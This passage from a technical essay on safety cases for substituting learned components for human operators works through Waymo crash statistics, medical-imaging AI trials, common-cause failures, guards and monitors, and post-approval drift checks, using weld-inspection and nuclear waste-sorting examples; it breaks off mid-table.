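IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The limits mainly concern where the cars drive and who makes them. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes.

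No other company publishes enough mileage data for a similar comparison. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought people would or might have reported, but without its mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether that number is high or low. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's record cannot be used as evidence in a safety case for another company's car, just as one weld classifier's test results could not be used in a safety case for a new one.

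The human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out. The standard in British law is a careful and competent driver. If careful drivers in Waymo's cities had two-thirds of the average crash rate, as in the invented example used earlier, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 73 per cent compared with careful drivers. In a related comparison that Waymo cites, made with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than owners of recent cars.

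### Injuries and empty cars

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, either between passengers or on the way to a depot. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate regardless of how well the software drives.

Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often human-driven and driverless crashes cause injury. Of the human-driven crashes, 66 per cent injured someone, compared with 28 per cent of all driverless crashes and 44 per cent of those in which the driverless car had passengers. The estimate covers only crashes that happened, so it doesn't mean that 42 per cent of Waymo's overall advantage disappears.

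Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which could lower their injury count because no one is inside to be hurt. Airbags, however, fire whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is 82 per cent, the same as for injuries. If empty cars explained most of the reduction in injuries, the reduction in airbag crashes should have been much smaller.

A rate per mile may not be the right measure, because the taxis also drive miles without passengers. Suppose a 10-mile taxi ride replaces a 10-mile trip in the passenger's own car, but the taxi drives another 6 miles empty. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, the ride carries the same risk as 16 × 0.18 = 2.9 miles in the car, a reduction of 71 per cent. If the ride replaces a train journey, all of its risk is extra. A city deciding whether to allow the service might care more about this change in total risk than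 about the rate per mile. A dutyholder would meet the same issue if cheap automated inspection led it to inspect more welds and repair more of them.

### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Fatal crashes are so rare that a large fleet can have few or none by luck. Teoh and colleagues recorded no fatal crashes among Waymo's cars, but at the human rate they would have expected only about one in 50 million miles.

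The mileage needed depends on the benchmark. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the national rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. By the failure-free rule, a fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. But the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and it is based on the number of people killed, whereas a fleet's rate is based on the number of its vehicles in fatal crashes.

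The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet that has had fatal crashes needs more miles than one that has had none to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower than this.

| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed |
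|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, which is enough only if it has been in no more than one fatal crash. Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes because, it says, its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant one. It groups them with serious-injury crashes, and the combined category contains only about three crashes.

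A fleet also needs enough miles to have a good chance of meeting the standard. One with 80 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have an 87 per cent chance at 286 million miles, so Waymo is close to the point where a comparison makes sense. A fleet with half as many fatal crashes as human drivers would need about 880 million miles for an 80 per cent chance. Waymo adds roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it would take another three years to reach that total, and its software would change in that time.

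The benchmark may also be too high for this purpose. Fatal crashes presumably happen more often on fast roads, where Waymo's cars have spent a smaller share of their time than human drivers have. If human drivers' fatal crash rate on Waymo's routes were half the benchmark, every figure in the table would double.

### What Waymo's safety case does with the data

Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each software release. It tests the candidate against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle itself, how it drives and how the company runs the service, and argues in its safety case that the result is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo does not claim that its crash statistics show the cars to be safe enough, but uses them afterwards to check whether the release process leads to the right decisions.

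A driverless fleet has to operate on public roads before its record can show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The human rate is 0.21 per million miles, so a fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and, according to the mileage in the IIHS study, had driven only about 10 million miles by the end of 2023. For more than three years, the case for allowing its cars on public roads had to rest on other evidence.

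Waymo also compares how its software avoids collisions with how a modelled driver would, assuming that driver is sober and watching the hazard. This model is closer to the careful and competent driver than any average crash rate is, but it covers only one conflict at a time. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo cannot use the model as a benchmark for crashes per mile.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, putting the software in the place of one of the drivers. When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash, though any driver who keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would avoid many of them. When it replaced the other driver, who had to react to somebody else's mistake, it avoided 82 per cent. The second test is harder and its result more informative,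 but that result depends on how well the simulation predicts what the other car would have done.

Pooling data across software releases is a weakness when fleet data feed back into a safety case. Most of Waymo's comparisons combine all its driverless miles, whatever software the cars were running. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles, so a new release no safer than they are would still have a 12 per cent chance of driving that far without one. For a good while after each release, then, the favourable statistics mostly describe earlier releases. They support the new one only if the company's process for approving changes is sound, and the safety case has to show that by other means.

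### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could do part of the second reader's job. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either ordinary double reading or reading supported by software. In the software group, each mammogram received a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

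This is a substitution in the sense used here, although a person still looked at every image. Most women's images were no longer read a second time, and the safety claim depended on the software's decision that one reading was enough.

Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. Radiologists found 338 cancers among the 53,043 women in the software group (6.4 per thousand) and 262 among the 52,872 in the ordinary group (5.0 per thousand). The false-alarm rates were 1.5 and 1.4 per cent. The software group required 44 per cent fewer readings.

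Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm. Of the 76 extra cancers in the software group, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some might never have done so. The number of cancers found also does not measure how many the readers missed.

The researchers therefore waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some of these develop after the screening, and others were already present. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2026 that, after two years of follow-up, there were 82 interval cancers in the software group (1.55 per thousand women) and 93 in the ordinary group (1.76 per thousand). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was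 just below the margin of 1.20 that the trial had set in advance, so the software arrangement met the trial's standard for being no worse, but it was not shown to be better. At the upper limit, there would be about one more interval cancer for every 3,100 women screened with the software.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 per cent with the software and 73.8 per cent without. Finding harmless cancers inflates this measure. Even if all 76 extra cancers were harmless, removing them would leave a sensitivity of 262 / (262 + 82) = 76.2 per cent, which is still no worse than ordinary reading. The interval cancers in the software group also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48), which would be hard to explain by overdiagnosis, though the numbers are small.

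The trial assigned women to groups at random, so it needed no adjusted benchmark and avoided the kind of argument raised about San Francisco. However, it measured radiologists and software working together. It does not show how well the software would do alone, or how much of the gain came from radiologists looking harder at images with a high score. All the women attended one regional screening programme, which used a single type of mammography machine and experienced readers. A hospital with different machines would be extending the result beyond the trial's operating domain.

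### Images that no person reads

Removing the last human reader is a larger step, and the evidence for it is different in kind. In a 2023 study in Radiology, a Danish team led by Plesner tested software that identifies normal chest X-rays so that a hospital could report them without a radiologist. The team ran the software on X-rays that radiologists had already assessed, from 1,529 patients, and specialists in chest imaging then decided which were actually abnormal.

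The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images and missed one of the 617 patients with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports picked up 72 per cent of the abnormalities. Many of the rest were minor findings that a busy radiologist might not think worth mentioning.

It achieved this by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so a hospital could have left about 8 per cent of its films to the software. It also cleared the ten abnormal images it missed, so one in 13 of the 130 films it cleared was abnormal. This error rate is closer to what a patient sent home would want to know than the 99 per cent detection rate, and it would be lower in a clinic where fewer patients were ill.

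The study used old images, so no patients were sent home based on the software's output. It could not show whether the ten missed patients would have come to harm, or whether doctors would have acted differently on an automatic report. A radiologist who reads a normal film may also notice that it belongs to the wrong patient, and accuracy figures would not measure the loss of that check.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for retinal damage in people with diabetes and decides whether to refer them, with no specialist reading the images. The trial supporting the authorisation, led by Abràmoff, enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs, as they would in routine use. The trial judged the software against an expert reading centre's diagnoses for the 819 patients with usable results. The software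 found 173 of the 198 patients with significant disease and wrongly referred 65 of the other 621.

The software therefore missed one in eight patients who had the disease, a rate that would be unacceptable in many safety cases. It is easier to accept here partly because the software tells patients with a clear result to come back in 12 months, and the disease usually advances slowly enough for a repeat examination to be useful. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so without the software they may not be screened at all. The trial did not follow patients to see who lost sight or measure how many cases a specialist would have missed in the same clinics, so it supports a claim about the software's absolute performance more than a claim that it matches human performance.

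### Choosing a design for the weld films

The Danish design is the easy one to copy for the weld proposal. The developers would collect old films, establish the true state of each weld and compare the software with the radiographers who read the films at the time. They could do this before any plant relied on the software, but it would show only whether the software reads films as well as people do, not what changes when people know the software is there.

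A randomised trial would detect those changes. The dutyholder could randomly assign welds to the old process or the new one and compare the outcomes. Leaks would be far too rare to count, but the trial could count defects found at the next inspection that were already visible on the earlier film, which are the equivalent of interval cancers. Even these would be scarce. MASAI had 175 interval cancers, but the invented plant, with two deep cracks per round and an inspector who misses one in twenty, would need 1,750 rounds of inspection to produce 175 missed cracks. The trial would therefore need many plants or planted defects, and planting defects would make it similar to the first design.

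Fleet statistics can show whether replacing human operators has reduced harm, which is what the public cares about most. But they can do so only after wide use, and only with an estimate of how people would have performed on the same roads or welds. A dutyholder who starts recording radiographers' misses now, while radiographers still read every film, will have a much better benchmark than one who tries to reconstruct it after they have gone.

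## Shared failures and the protections around the component

A component can fail less often than the operator it replaces and still make the plant more dangerous. The fifth premise requires the component's failures to be sufficiently independent of failures in the other protections, and an average failure rate doesn't reveal whether they are. The formula used earlier for an operator and a supervisor applies to any two protections, A and B:

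P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The last term equals B's ordinary failure probability only if the two fail independently.

In the pump example, the automatic shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000. Suppose that half of these failures happen because the flow sensor has frozen at a normal reading. The operator's alarm comes from the pump motor, so a frozen flow sensor does not affect it, and the operator still fails 5 per cent of the time. The accident frequency is therefore five in a million a year, the figure given in the safety case.

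A component that reads the flow sensor now replaces the operator. It fails on only 2 per cent of ordinary demands, but on every demand when the sensor is frozen. If the automatic system has failed, the probability that the component fails too is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.51,

and the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.51, or 51 in a million. The component fails less than half as often as the operator did, yet accidents are ten times as frequent. It would lose its whole advantage if the sensor caused only about 3 per cent of the automatic system's failures.

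Ordinary testing would probably not show this. Supporting a failure probability of 0.02 takes 149 failure-free demands, and the sensor freezes on only one demand in 2,000, so the test has only a 7 per cent chance of including even one frozen sensor. The engineers have to freeze the sensor deliberately and see how the component responds. The remedy may be inexpensive. If the component also reads the motor signal and recognises a stopped pump from that alone, the frequency falls to two in a million.

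Analysts already look for shared causes when they assess human failures. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's method for pairs of human failures. The analyst asks whether the two tasks share equipment, a location, people, timing or procedures. The probability of the second failure stays the same if the tasks share nothing relevant and becomes 1 under complete dependence. The method does not cover learned components, but a dutyholder could ask similar questions about one, and also ask whether it shares a power supply, a supplier or training data with the other protection.

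### Twenty sites with the same component

A company runs 20 plants, and a disturbance on the electricity grid stops the main pump at all of them. If each plant has an operator who fails with probability 0.05, the company can expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 failure. If each has a copy of a component that fails with probability 0.02, the expected number is 0.4. But one cause, such as an unusual voltage pattern that the model misreads, could make every copy fail at once.

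| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance of no failures | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent operators | 1.0 | 36% | 0.26% |
| Components, no shared causes | 0.4 | 67% | 0.004% |
| Components, a quarter of the failure probability shared | 0.4 | 73% | 0.50% |
| Components, all of it shared | 0.4 | 98% | 2% |

The expected number of failures is the same in all three component rows. In the last row, 98 disturbances in 100 cause no failures and the other two cause 20 each.

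If each failure does a separate, limited amount of harm, the average is the right measure, and the components are better in every row. But the average is the wrong measure if failures that happen together do more harm than the same failures would separately. Suppose the company has enough emergency crews for four plants. With operators, about one disturbance in 400 overwhelms the crews. With components that share a quarter of their failure probability, one in 200 does, and if they share all of it, one in 50 does.

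Operators' errors are not fully independent either. The same training course may have taught all 20 operators the same mistake, so a fair comparison needs an estimate of shared causes of failure for both the operators and the model. But 20 people with different experience may not all follow a bad instruction, whereas 20 copies of a fixed model give the same answer to the same input.

Identical copies have an advantage when failures come at different times. If the component at one plant misreads a fault, the company can correct the other 19 copies before the same fault occurs elsewhere, whereas one operator's lesson is harder to pass on to others. The greatest danger therefore comes from causes that reach every plant before anyone can react. The company could reduce this danger by using two different models at ten plants each, but it would then have to assure both.

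### A detector that checks only what the software finds

The waste-sorting proposal in ONR's trial project has a different kind of dependence. Software would replace the workers who pick out intermediate-level waste by sight. The gamma detector measures only the items the software picks out, so nothing corrects the software when it overlooks an item.

At its current detection rate of about 80 per cent, the software would leave 20 of every 100 such items among the low-level waste. The probability that the detector fails to catch an item, given that the software has missed it, is 1, so the two together miss

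0.2 × 1 = 20 per cent.

The camera and the detector work on entirely different physical principles, which is a good reason to expect independent failures unless one of them determines what the other measures.

A detector that also scanned the waste left behind could catch the software's misses. If it overlooked 5 per cent of them, one item in 100 would go to the wrong place. The detector might realistically overlook more, because waste lying on top of an item makes it hard for a camera to see and also blocks some of its radiation. If the detector overlooked 30 per cent of the software's misses, six items in 100 would go to the wrong place.

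The 80 per cent figure is for software still in development, and the stated aim is to sort faster while keeping the record of no misplaced items. ONR says the proposal forms part of a defence with several independent levels, but does not identify one that would check the items left behind, so the dutyholder would have to do so. Scanning everything would slow the work, but ONR cites an estimate that automated sorting would save over £400 million across Britain's nuclear clean-up sites. Compared with those savings, the cost of a second detector would probably not be grossly disproportionate.

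ONR also suggests using trials or early operation to count the software's errors, with stricter controls at the start that the dutyholder can relax once they prove unnecessary. The facility's designers would have to leave room for those controls. A detector over both waste streams from the first day would catch and count the software's misses.

### Guards

A guard is a simpler device, assured separately from the component, that blocks or limits the component's unsafe outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard describe an architecture in which guards check a learned component and a recovery function acts when a guard finds a problem. They keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery function because the safety case relies more heavily on these than on the component.

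Their guards are of three kinds:

- An environment guard checks that conditions are ones the component can handle. A photocell, for example, can stop a drone from flying in bad light.
- A health guard looks for signs of trouble inside the component, such as an answer that changes when the input changes slightly.
- A behaviour guard checks the component's outputs against fixed limits.

Behaviour guards are best at limiting physical actions. A few lines of conventional code can stop a component from opening a valve too far, whatever the component has learned. Such a limit cannot catch a wrong judgement about a weld, because "no defect" is an acceptable answer for any film, and a guard would have to be able to read the film to tell when that answer was wrong.

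The exception is a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A learned component might propose an order for moving 50 waste drums, and a conventional program could check that no two incompatible drums are ever side by side. The component could be wrong most of the time without creating a danger, as long as the program rejected every unsafe plan.

Environment guards work well for large, measurable differences. For the weld films, conventional software could reject a film that is too pale or came from the wrong scanner. Subtle differences are much harder to detect because nobody can list them, and a detector that learns what is normal from the component's training data has the same gaps as that data. NCC Group advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present.

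Health guards are weaker because they are more closely connected to the component. The component's confidence score is not a dependable warning, since a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Testing whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly adds some information, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that a model may give the same answer to a whole range of unfamiliar inputs. For example, a component trained without examples of a particular kind of crack could consistently miss it despite such changes.

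#### Guards for cameras

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines these difficulties with a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Most vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so a conventional guard has nothing to compare the answer with. Engineers have turned to monitors that are also learned from data, which brings back many of the problems the guard was meant to avoid.

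Monitors can check whether the aircraft is in its permitted operating conditions, whether the image resembles the training data, or whether the network is likely to be wrong. These checks can disagree, because a network may find the runway in an image unlike any it has seen and miss it in one that looks ordinary. In an experiment on runway detection, the monitors complemented one another, but each added monitor also reduced the system's availability.

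A guard can fail for the same reason as the component if both use the same camera. Bloomfield and colleagues propose giving the guard a different kind of input and running it on a separate computer. If some dependence remains, the dutyholder should include it in the calculation.

### What a strict guard costs

A guard has to keep the component within a region where it is both safe and useful, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a region may not exist in a form that a guard can check. If the guard intervenes too readily, there is little benefit in having the component. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the extreme case of a monitor that warns on every input, which makes the monitored network safe but means it performs badly.

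*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates this trade-off into three quantities. Safety gain is the improvement the monitor brings, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful performance lost. Suppose a component reads 10,000 weld films and misses five serious defects. A guard sends doubtful films to a radiographer, who we assume finds every defect on them.

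| Films the guard sends to the radiographer | Missed defects caught (safety gain) | Missed defects left (residual hazard) | Films a person must read (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 2 | 200 |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 10,000 |

The loosest setting catches three defects with 200 readings. The next setting catches a fourth with another 2,800 readings, and the last catches a fifth with 7,000 more. At the last setting, the plant is back to its old process and also has to pay for the software. Under ALARP, the dutyholder would have to show why it stopped at one setting rather than the next.

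A guard that is too strict can also reduce safety. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards among the reasons to doubt a safety case, because the wider system has to cope with each intervention. A guard that brakes a car for every doubtful shape may prevent a collision with a pedestrian but cause several rear-end collisions, making its safety gain negative.

### Cheaper proofs help the guard

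A dutyholder can sometimes prove mathematically that a guard's code meets its specification. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most projects, but this is changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years.

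According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show only that programs exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, when started from particular entry points with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They also assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A guard needs a further proof that it enforces the right limit, since code that lets a coolant reach 900 degrees instead of 90 may never crash. But a guard is short and has a specification, so engineers can state what they want to prove.

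They cannot do this for the learned part of a weld reader, which has no complete specification. A proof about the code that runs the model would show only that the software returns an answer, not that the answer is right.

A proof of the guard also helps with dependence. Safety engineers sometimes argue that a simple program is possibly perfect, meaning that it may contain no faults at all. (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* considers this unlikely for a neural network.) A guard without faults stops every dangerous output, so the component and the guard can fail together only if the guard contains a fault. Whether it contains one was settled before the demand arose, and has nothing to do with how difficult that demand is for the component. Therefore

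P(both fail) ≤ P(component fails) × P(guard contains a fault).

If the component fails on 2 per cent of demands, and the assessor judges there is a 1 per cent chance that the guard contains a fault, both fail on at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of demands. The assessor doesn't have to show that the component and the guard tend to fail in different situations. However, the formula covers only faults in the guard's design. The guard's specification must include every dangerous output, and its sensors and hardware can still break, as the frozen flow sensor did.

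### Falling back to a safe state

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several recovery actions for when a guard finds a problem, including overriding the component briefly, continuing at reduced speed, pausing, and abandoning the task. A vehicle that has lost all its sensors might slow down and stop, a strategy they call "eyes closed".

These actions protect people only if there is a safe state and the system can reach it in time. A weld reader can do this easily by leaving the film for a radiographer. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than before, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

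Conventional backup equipment probably can't do the component's job, so NCC Group expects the fallback will usually be a person. But replacing the operator with the component may have removed that person. If someone remains, the component's failure can make their task harder than it was when they did it alone. Kichline and colleagues list three ways one human failure can make another more likely, and two are especially relevant here.

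A failure changes the conditions for whoever acts next. In an earlier example, the plant could go 40 minutes without its pump, and the operator needed 12 minutes to start the standby pump, plus up to 10 to recover from an error. If the component spends 25 minutes trying to start the wrong pump before a guard intervenes, the operator has 15 minutes left. That is enough time to start the standby pump, but it leaves only 3 minutes to recover from an error.

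The other is competition for limited resources, including staff. Suppose that one specialist covers the 20 plants, and that each component needs help 1 per cent of the time. If these periods are independent, two or more plants need the specialist at once about 1.7 per cent of the time. If they have a shared cause, all 20 plants need help together, and the specialist can help only one. A safety case that credits the specialist at each plant separately would count the same person 20 times.

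### Different models and different sensors

Another protection is to use several components and act on the majority answer. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1 per cent. They stress that the calculation needs evidence that the sensors are independent, or at least a limit on how dependent they are.

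A small shared weakness can remove much of the benefit of majority voting. Suppose 5 per cent of objects are of a kind missing from the training data for all five sensors, so every sensor misses them. Each sensor still detects 90 per cent of objects overall, and the sensors' errors on other objects are independent. A majority vote then detects only 94.9 per cent of objects, missing about six times as many as it would if all the errors were independent.

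The system can detect some shared difficulties more easily than others. In heavy rain, several sensors may perform badly at once, but Bloomfield and colleagues expect their errors to be inconsistent, and the system can treat disagreement as a warning. If an object was missing from the training data, the sensors may all fail to report it every time, so the system gets no warning because they don't disagree.

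Training a second model on the same films therefore adds less protection than it seems to, even if another team designs it, because both models learn from the same labels, including the wrong ones. A different type of measurement usually adds more. A crack at an unfavourable angle to the X-ray beam may leave no visible mark on the film. No person or model will then find it on the film, but ultrasound might detect it.

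### Where to keep a person

A retained radiographer adds protection to the extent that they find defects the component misses. They are more likely to find these defects if they read the film before seeing the software's answer, because people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions. The protection also depends on which films they read.

Suppose that a plant has 100 serious defects, 90 in thin pipes and 10 in thick ones. The component misses 2 per cent of those in thin pipes and 20 per cent of those in thick pipes. Ultrasound also finds thick pipes difficult, and misses 10 and 50 per cent. Within each group the failures are independent. The number of defects that get past both is

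- 90 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.18 in thin pipes
- 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0 in thick pipes.

The total is 1.18. Multiplying the average miss rates, 3.8 per cent for the component and 14 per cent for ultrasound, would give 0.53, less than half the true figure. Their misses are correlated because the same welds are difficult for both inspections, not because a single event disables both.

If the radiographer reads a random tenth of the films and finds 90 per cent of the defects that the component missed on them, the total falls only from 1.18 to 1.07. If thick pipes account for a tenth of the welds, and the radiographer reads those films instead with the same success, the total falls to 0.28. The radiographer does the same amount of work, but on the welds where the other two protections are both weak. To arrange this, the dutyholder needs test results for each inspection by type of weld, and a record of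 which defects both inspections missed.

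## Keeping the claim true after approval

A dutyholder's evidence covers one version of a model, used on films from particular equipment at a particular plant. Any of these can change after approval. An unchanged model will keep giving the same answers on the original test films, so repeating that test would not reveal most of the changes that matter.

### How a sound claim goes out of date

The films may change. An ageing X-ray tube produces paler images, and a new scanner may add marks that the software has never processed. The mix of work may also change. One component described earlier missed 2.4 per cent of defects at a plant with mostly thin pipes and 10.8 per cent at a plant with many thick ones. The miss rate at a single plant could rise from the first figure to the second if the plant started inspecting a different part of its cooling system.

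The correct answer can change even if the films do not. If engineers tighten the acceptance standard for pores, the software will keep accepting pores that no longer meet it. Specialists call this concept drift, because the relation between the input and the correct output has changed.

Sometimes the model itself changes. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an application built on another company's language model may be unable to freeze the version it tested, because the supplier can update the model without notice. The dutyholder's evidence may then be about a model that is no longer in use.

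According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, Vela and colleagues studied 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields and found that performance worsened over time in 91 per cent of them. Stable performance is therefore a poor default assumption, although we cannot use that figure to predict what share of medical or industrial tools will deteriorate.

Failures can also begin outside the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Two of them stopped receiving images. In one case, staff had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer systems broke the route to the algorithm. The team noticed because the weekly number of runs fell to zero.

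A partial failure would have been harder to spot. If staff had renamed the scans on only one of five machines, the count would have fallen by about a fifth, which could also happen in a quiet week. A plant can make this kind of failure harmless by treating a film with no result as unread instead of clear.

### What disappears with the radiographer

When a radiographer reads every film, each disagreement with the software is a possible error to investigate. After the substitution, the radiographer mainly sees films that the software has flagged. The plant then learns about nearly all of the software's false alarms but almost none of the defects it misses.

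Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for hospitals in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Radiology departments check quality partly by auditing discrepancies between reports, which they cannot do if no radiologist has reported the image. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm can replace these audits, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. A missed weld defect gives even less feedback, since it may stay in a pipe for years without causing a leak.

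Suppose a plant takes 5,000 films a year and 2 per cent of them show serious defects. The software misses 10 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound films. In an average year it flags 90 defective films and 245 sound ones, or 335 in total. If its miss rate doubles, the total falls to 325. Chance alone moves the total by about 18 in a typical year, so nobody would notice the drop. The radiographer would confirm 80 defects instead of 90, and the plant might conclude that its welders had improved.

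Some methods try to detect deterioration without knowing the correct answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one designed to react to harmful changes in the data and ignore harmless ones. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and a dutyholder would have to show that its own films satisfy them. Cook and colleagues' simpler alerts warn the team when images come from an unfamiliar scanner model or when a measurement falls outside the range seen before, but Cook and colleagues still need people to find wrong outputs.

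### How many cleared films a person must check

The obvious remedy is for a radiographer to read a random sample of the films the software cleared. At the error rates above, the software flags 67 of every 1,000 films and clears the other 933. Two of the cleared films, or about one in 470, contain a defect.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these defects, the radiographer must read n films, where

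1 − (1 − 2/933)ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

This is the failure-free rule again, and it gives n ≈ 1,400. If the radiographer finds only 90 per cent of the defects on the films they read, the number rises to about 1,550. At the plant with 5,000 films a year, a radiographer who reads a tenth of the cleared films would take three years to read 1,400.

Finding one missed defect would not show that anything was wrong, because the dutyholder accepted software that misses one defect in ten. In 1,400 cleared films, software performing as approved leaves three missed defects on average, or six if its miss rate doubles. The dutyholder might raise the alarm at seven or more, which luck alone would produce only 3 per cent of the time. But that alarm would detect a doubled miss rate only 39 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 84 per cent, with a similar risk of a false alarm, takes about 4,700 cleared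 films, which is every film the software clears in a year.

Testing the software on welds with known defects is far more efficient. If the plant keeps 100 such welds and runs their films through the software, the software should miss about 10. Software with an unchanged miss rate would reach a limit of 16 misses by chance 4 per cent of the time, while software with a doubled miss rate would reach it 87 per cent of the time. These 100 films make a slightly better test than 4,700 taken at random.

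The plant has to X-ray these reference welds again for each check, using its current equipment, because old images would not show the effect of an ageing X-ray tube. Even new images cannot show whether the component handles a kind of defect poorly if the reference set doesn't include it, so the plant still needs a random sample of real films.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a way to get more information from a small sample. The method takes provisional answers from a second model for all the unlabelled cases and corrects that model's bias using a few true answers from people. This should work well for common errors but would help less with weld films, because a tenth of a year's cleared films contains only about one missed defect from which to estimate the correction.

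How often the plant should check the software depends partly on what it would have to do after a failed check, because every film the software had cleared since the last successful check would be in doubt. Radiographers would have to reread about 390 films with monthly checks but almost 4,700 with yearly checks, and by then some of the welds might be out of reach inside a working reactor.

### Which changes need new tests

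ONR does not expect every change to require complete revalidation, and suggests checking whether a change affects the inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. For the weld software, the assessment might lead to rules like these:

| Change | What the dutyholder repeats |
|---|---|
| Same model on a new computer | A run of stored films, which must give the same answers as before |
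| New scanner | Tests for misses and false alarms on films from that scanner |
| New alloy or pipe thickness | The definition of the operating domain, and tests on the new welds |
| Ultrasonic inspection dropped | The risk calculation, though the software's own test results still stand |
| Retrained or updated model | All the tests |

The last rule is consistent with *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, which calls for developers to repeat all pre-deployment tests whenever they refine a model. A better average is not enough, because the new version may miss different defects. It might miss 8 of the 100 reference defects where the old version missed 10, but 5 of those 8 might be defects that the old version found. If those 5 are in thick pipes, where ultrasound is also weak, the new version could let more defects past both inspections.

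Retraining is not always the right response to a decline in performance. Both *PRIME 2.0* and *High Time for Pathology AI* put finding the cause first. If the films are pale because the X-ray tube is failing, the plant needs a new tube. Retraining the software on pale films would adapt it to the fault, but the faintest cracks might no longer be visible to anyone on those films.

Stored films can also help detect unannounced updates. A fixed model should give the same answers to the same files every day, so a plant that runs a few hundred of them each morning will probably notice if a supplier has replaced the model. ONR wants supply contracts to provide for secure and traceable updates. The dutyholder also needs to be able to return to the previous version, so the supplier must still make it available.

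### Tying measurements to claims

A safety case written once and reviewed every ten years would not keep up with changes like these. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues to link each claim to live measurements, called safety performance indicators. The proposal concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, but it suits a weld reader at least as well, because claims about a weld reader are easier to measure.

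| Claim | Measurement | Response if it is outside its limit |
|---|---|---|
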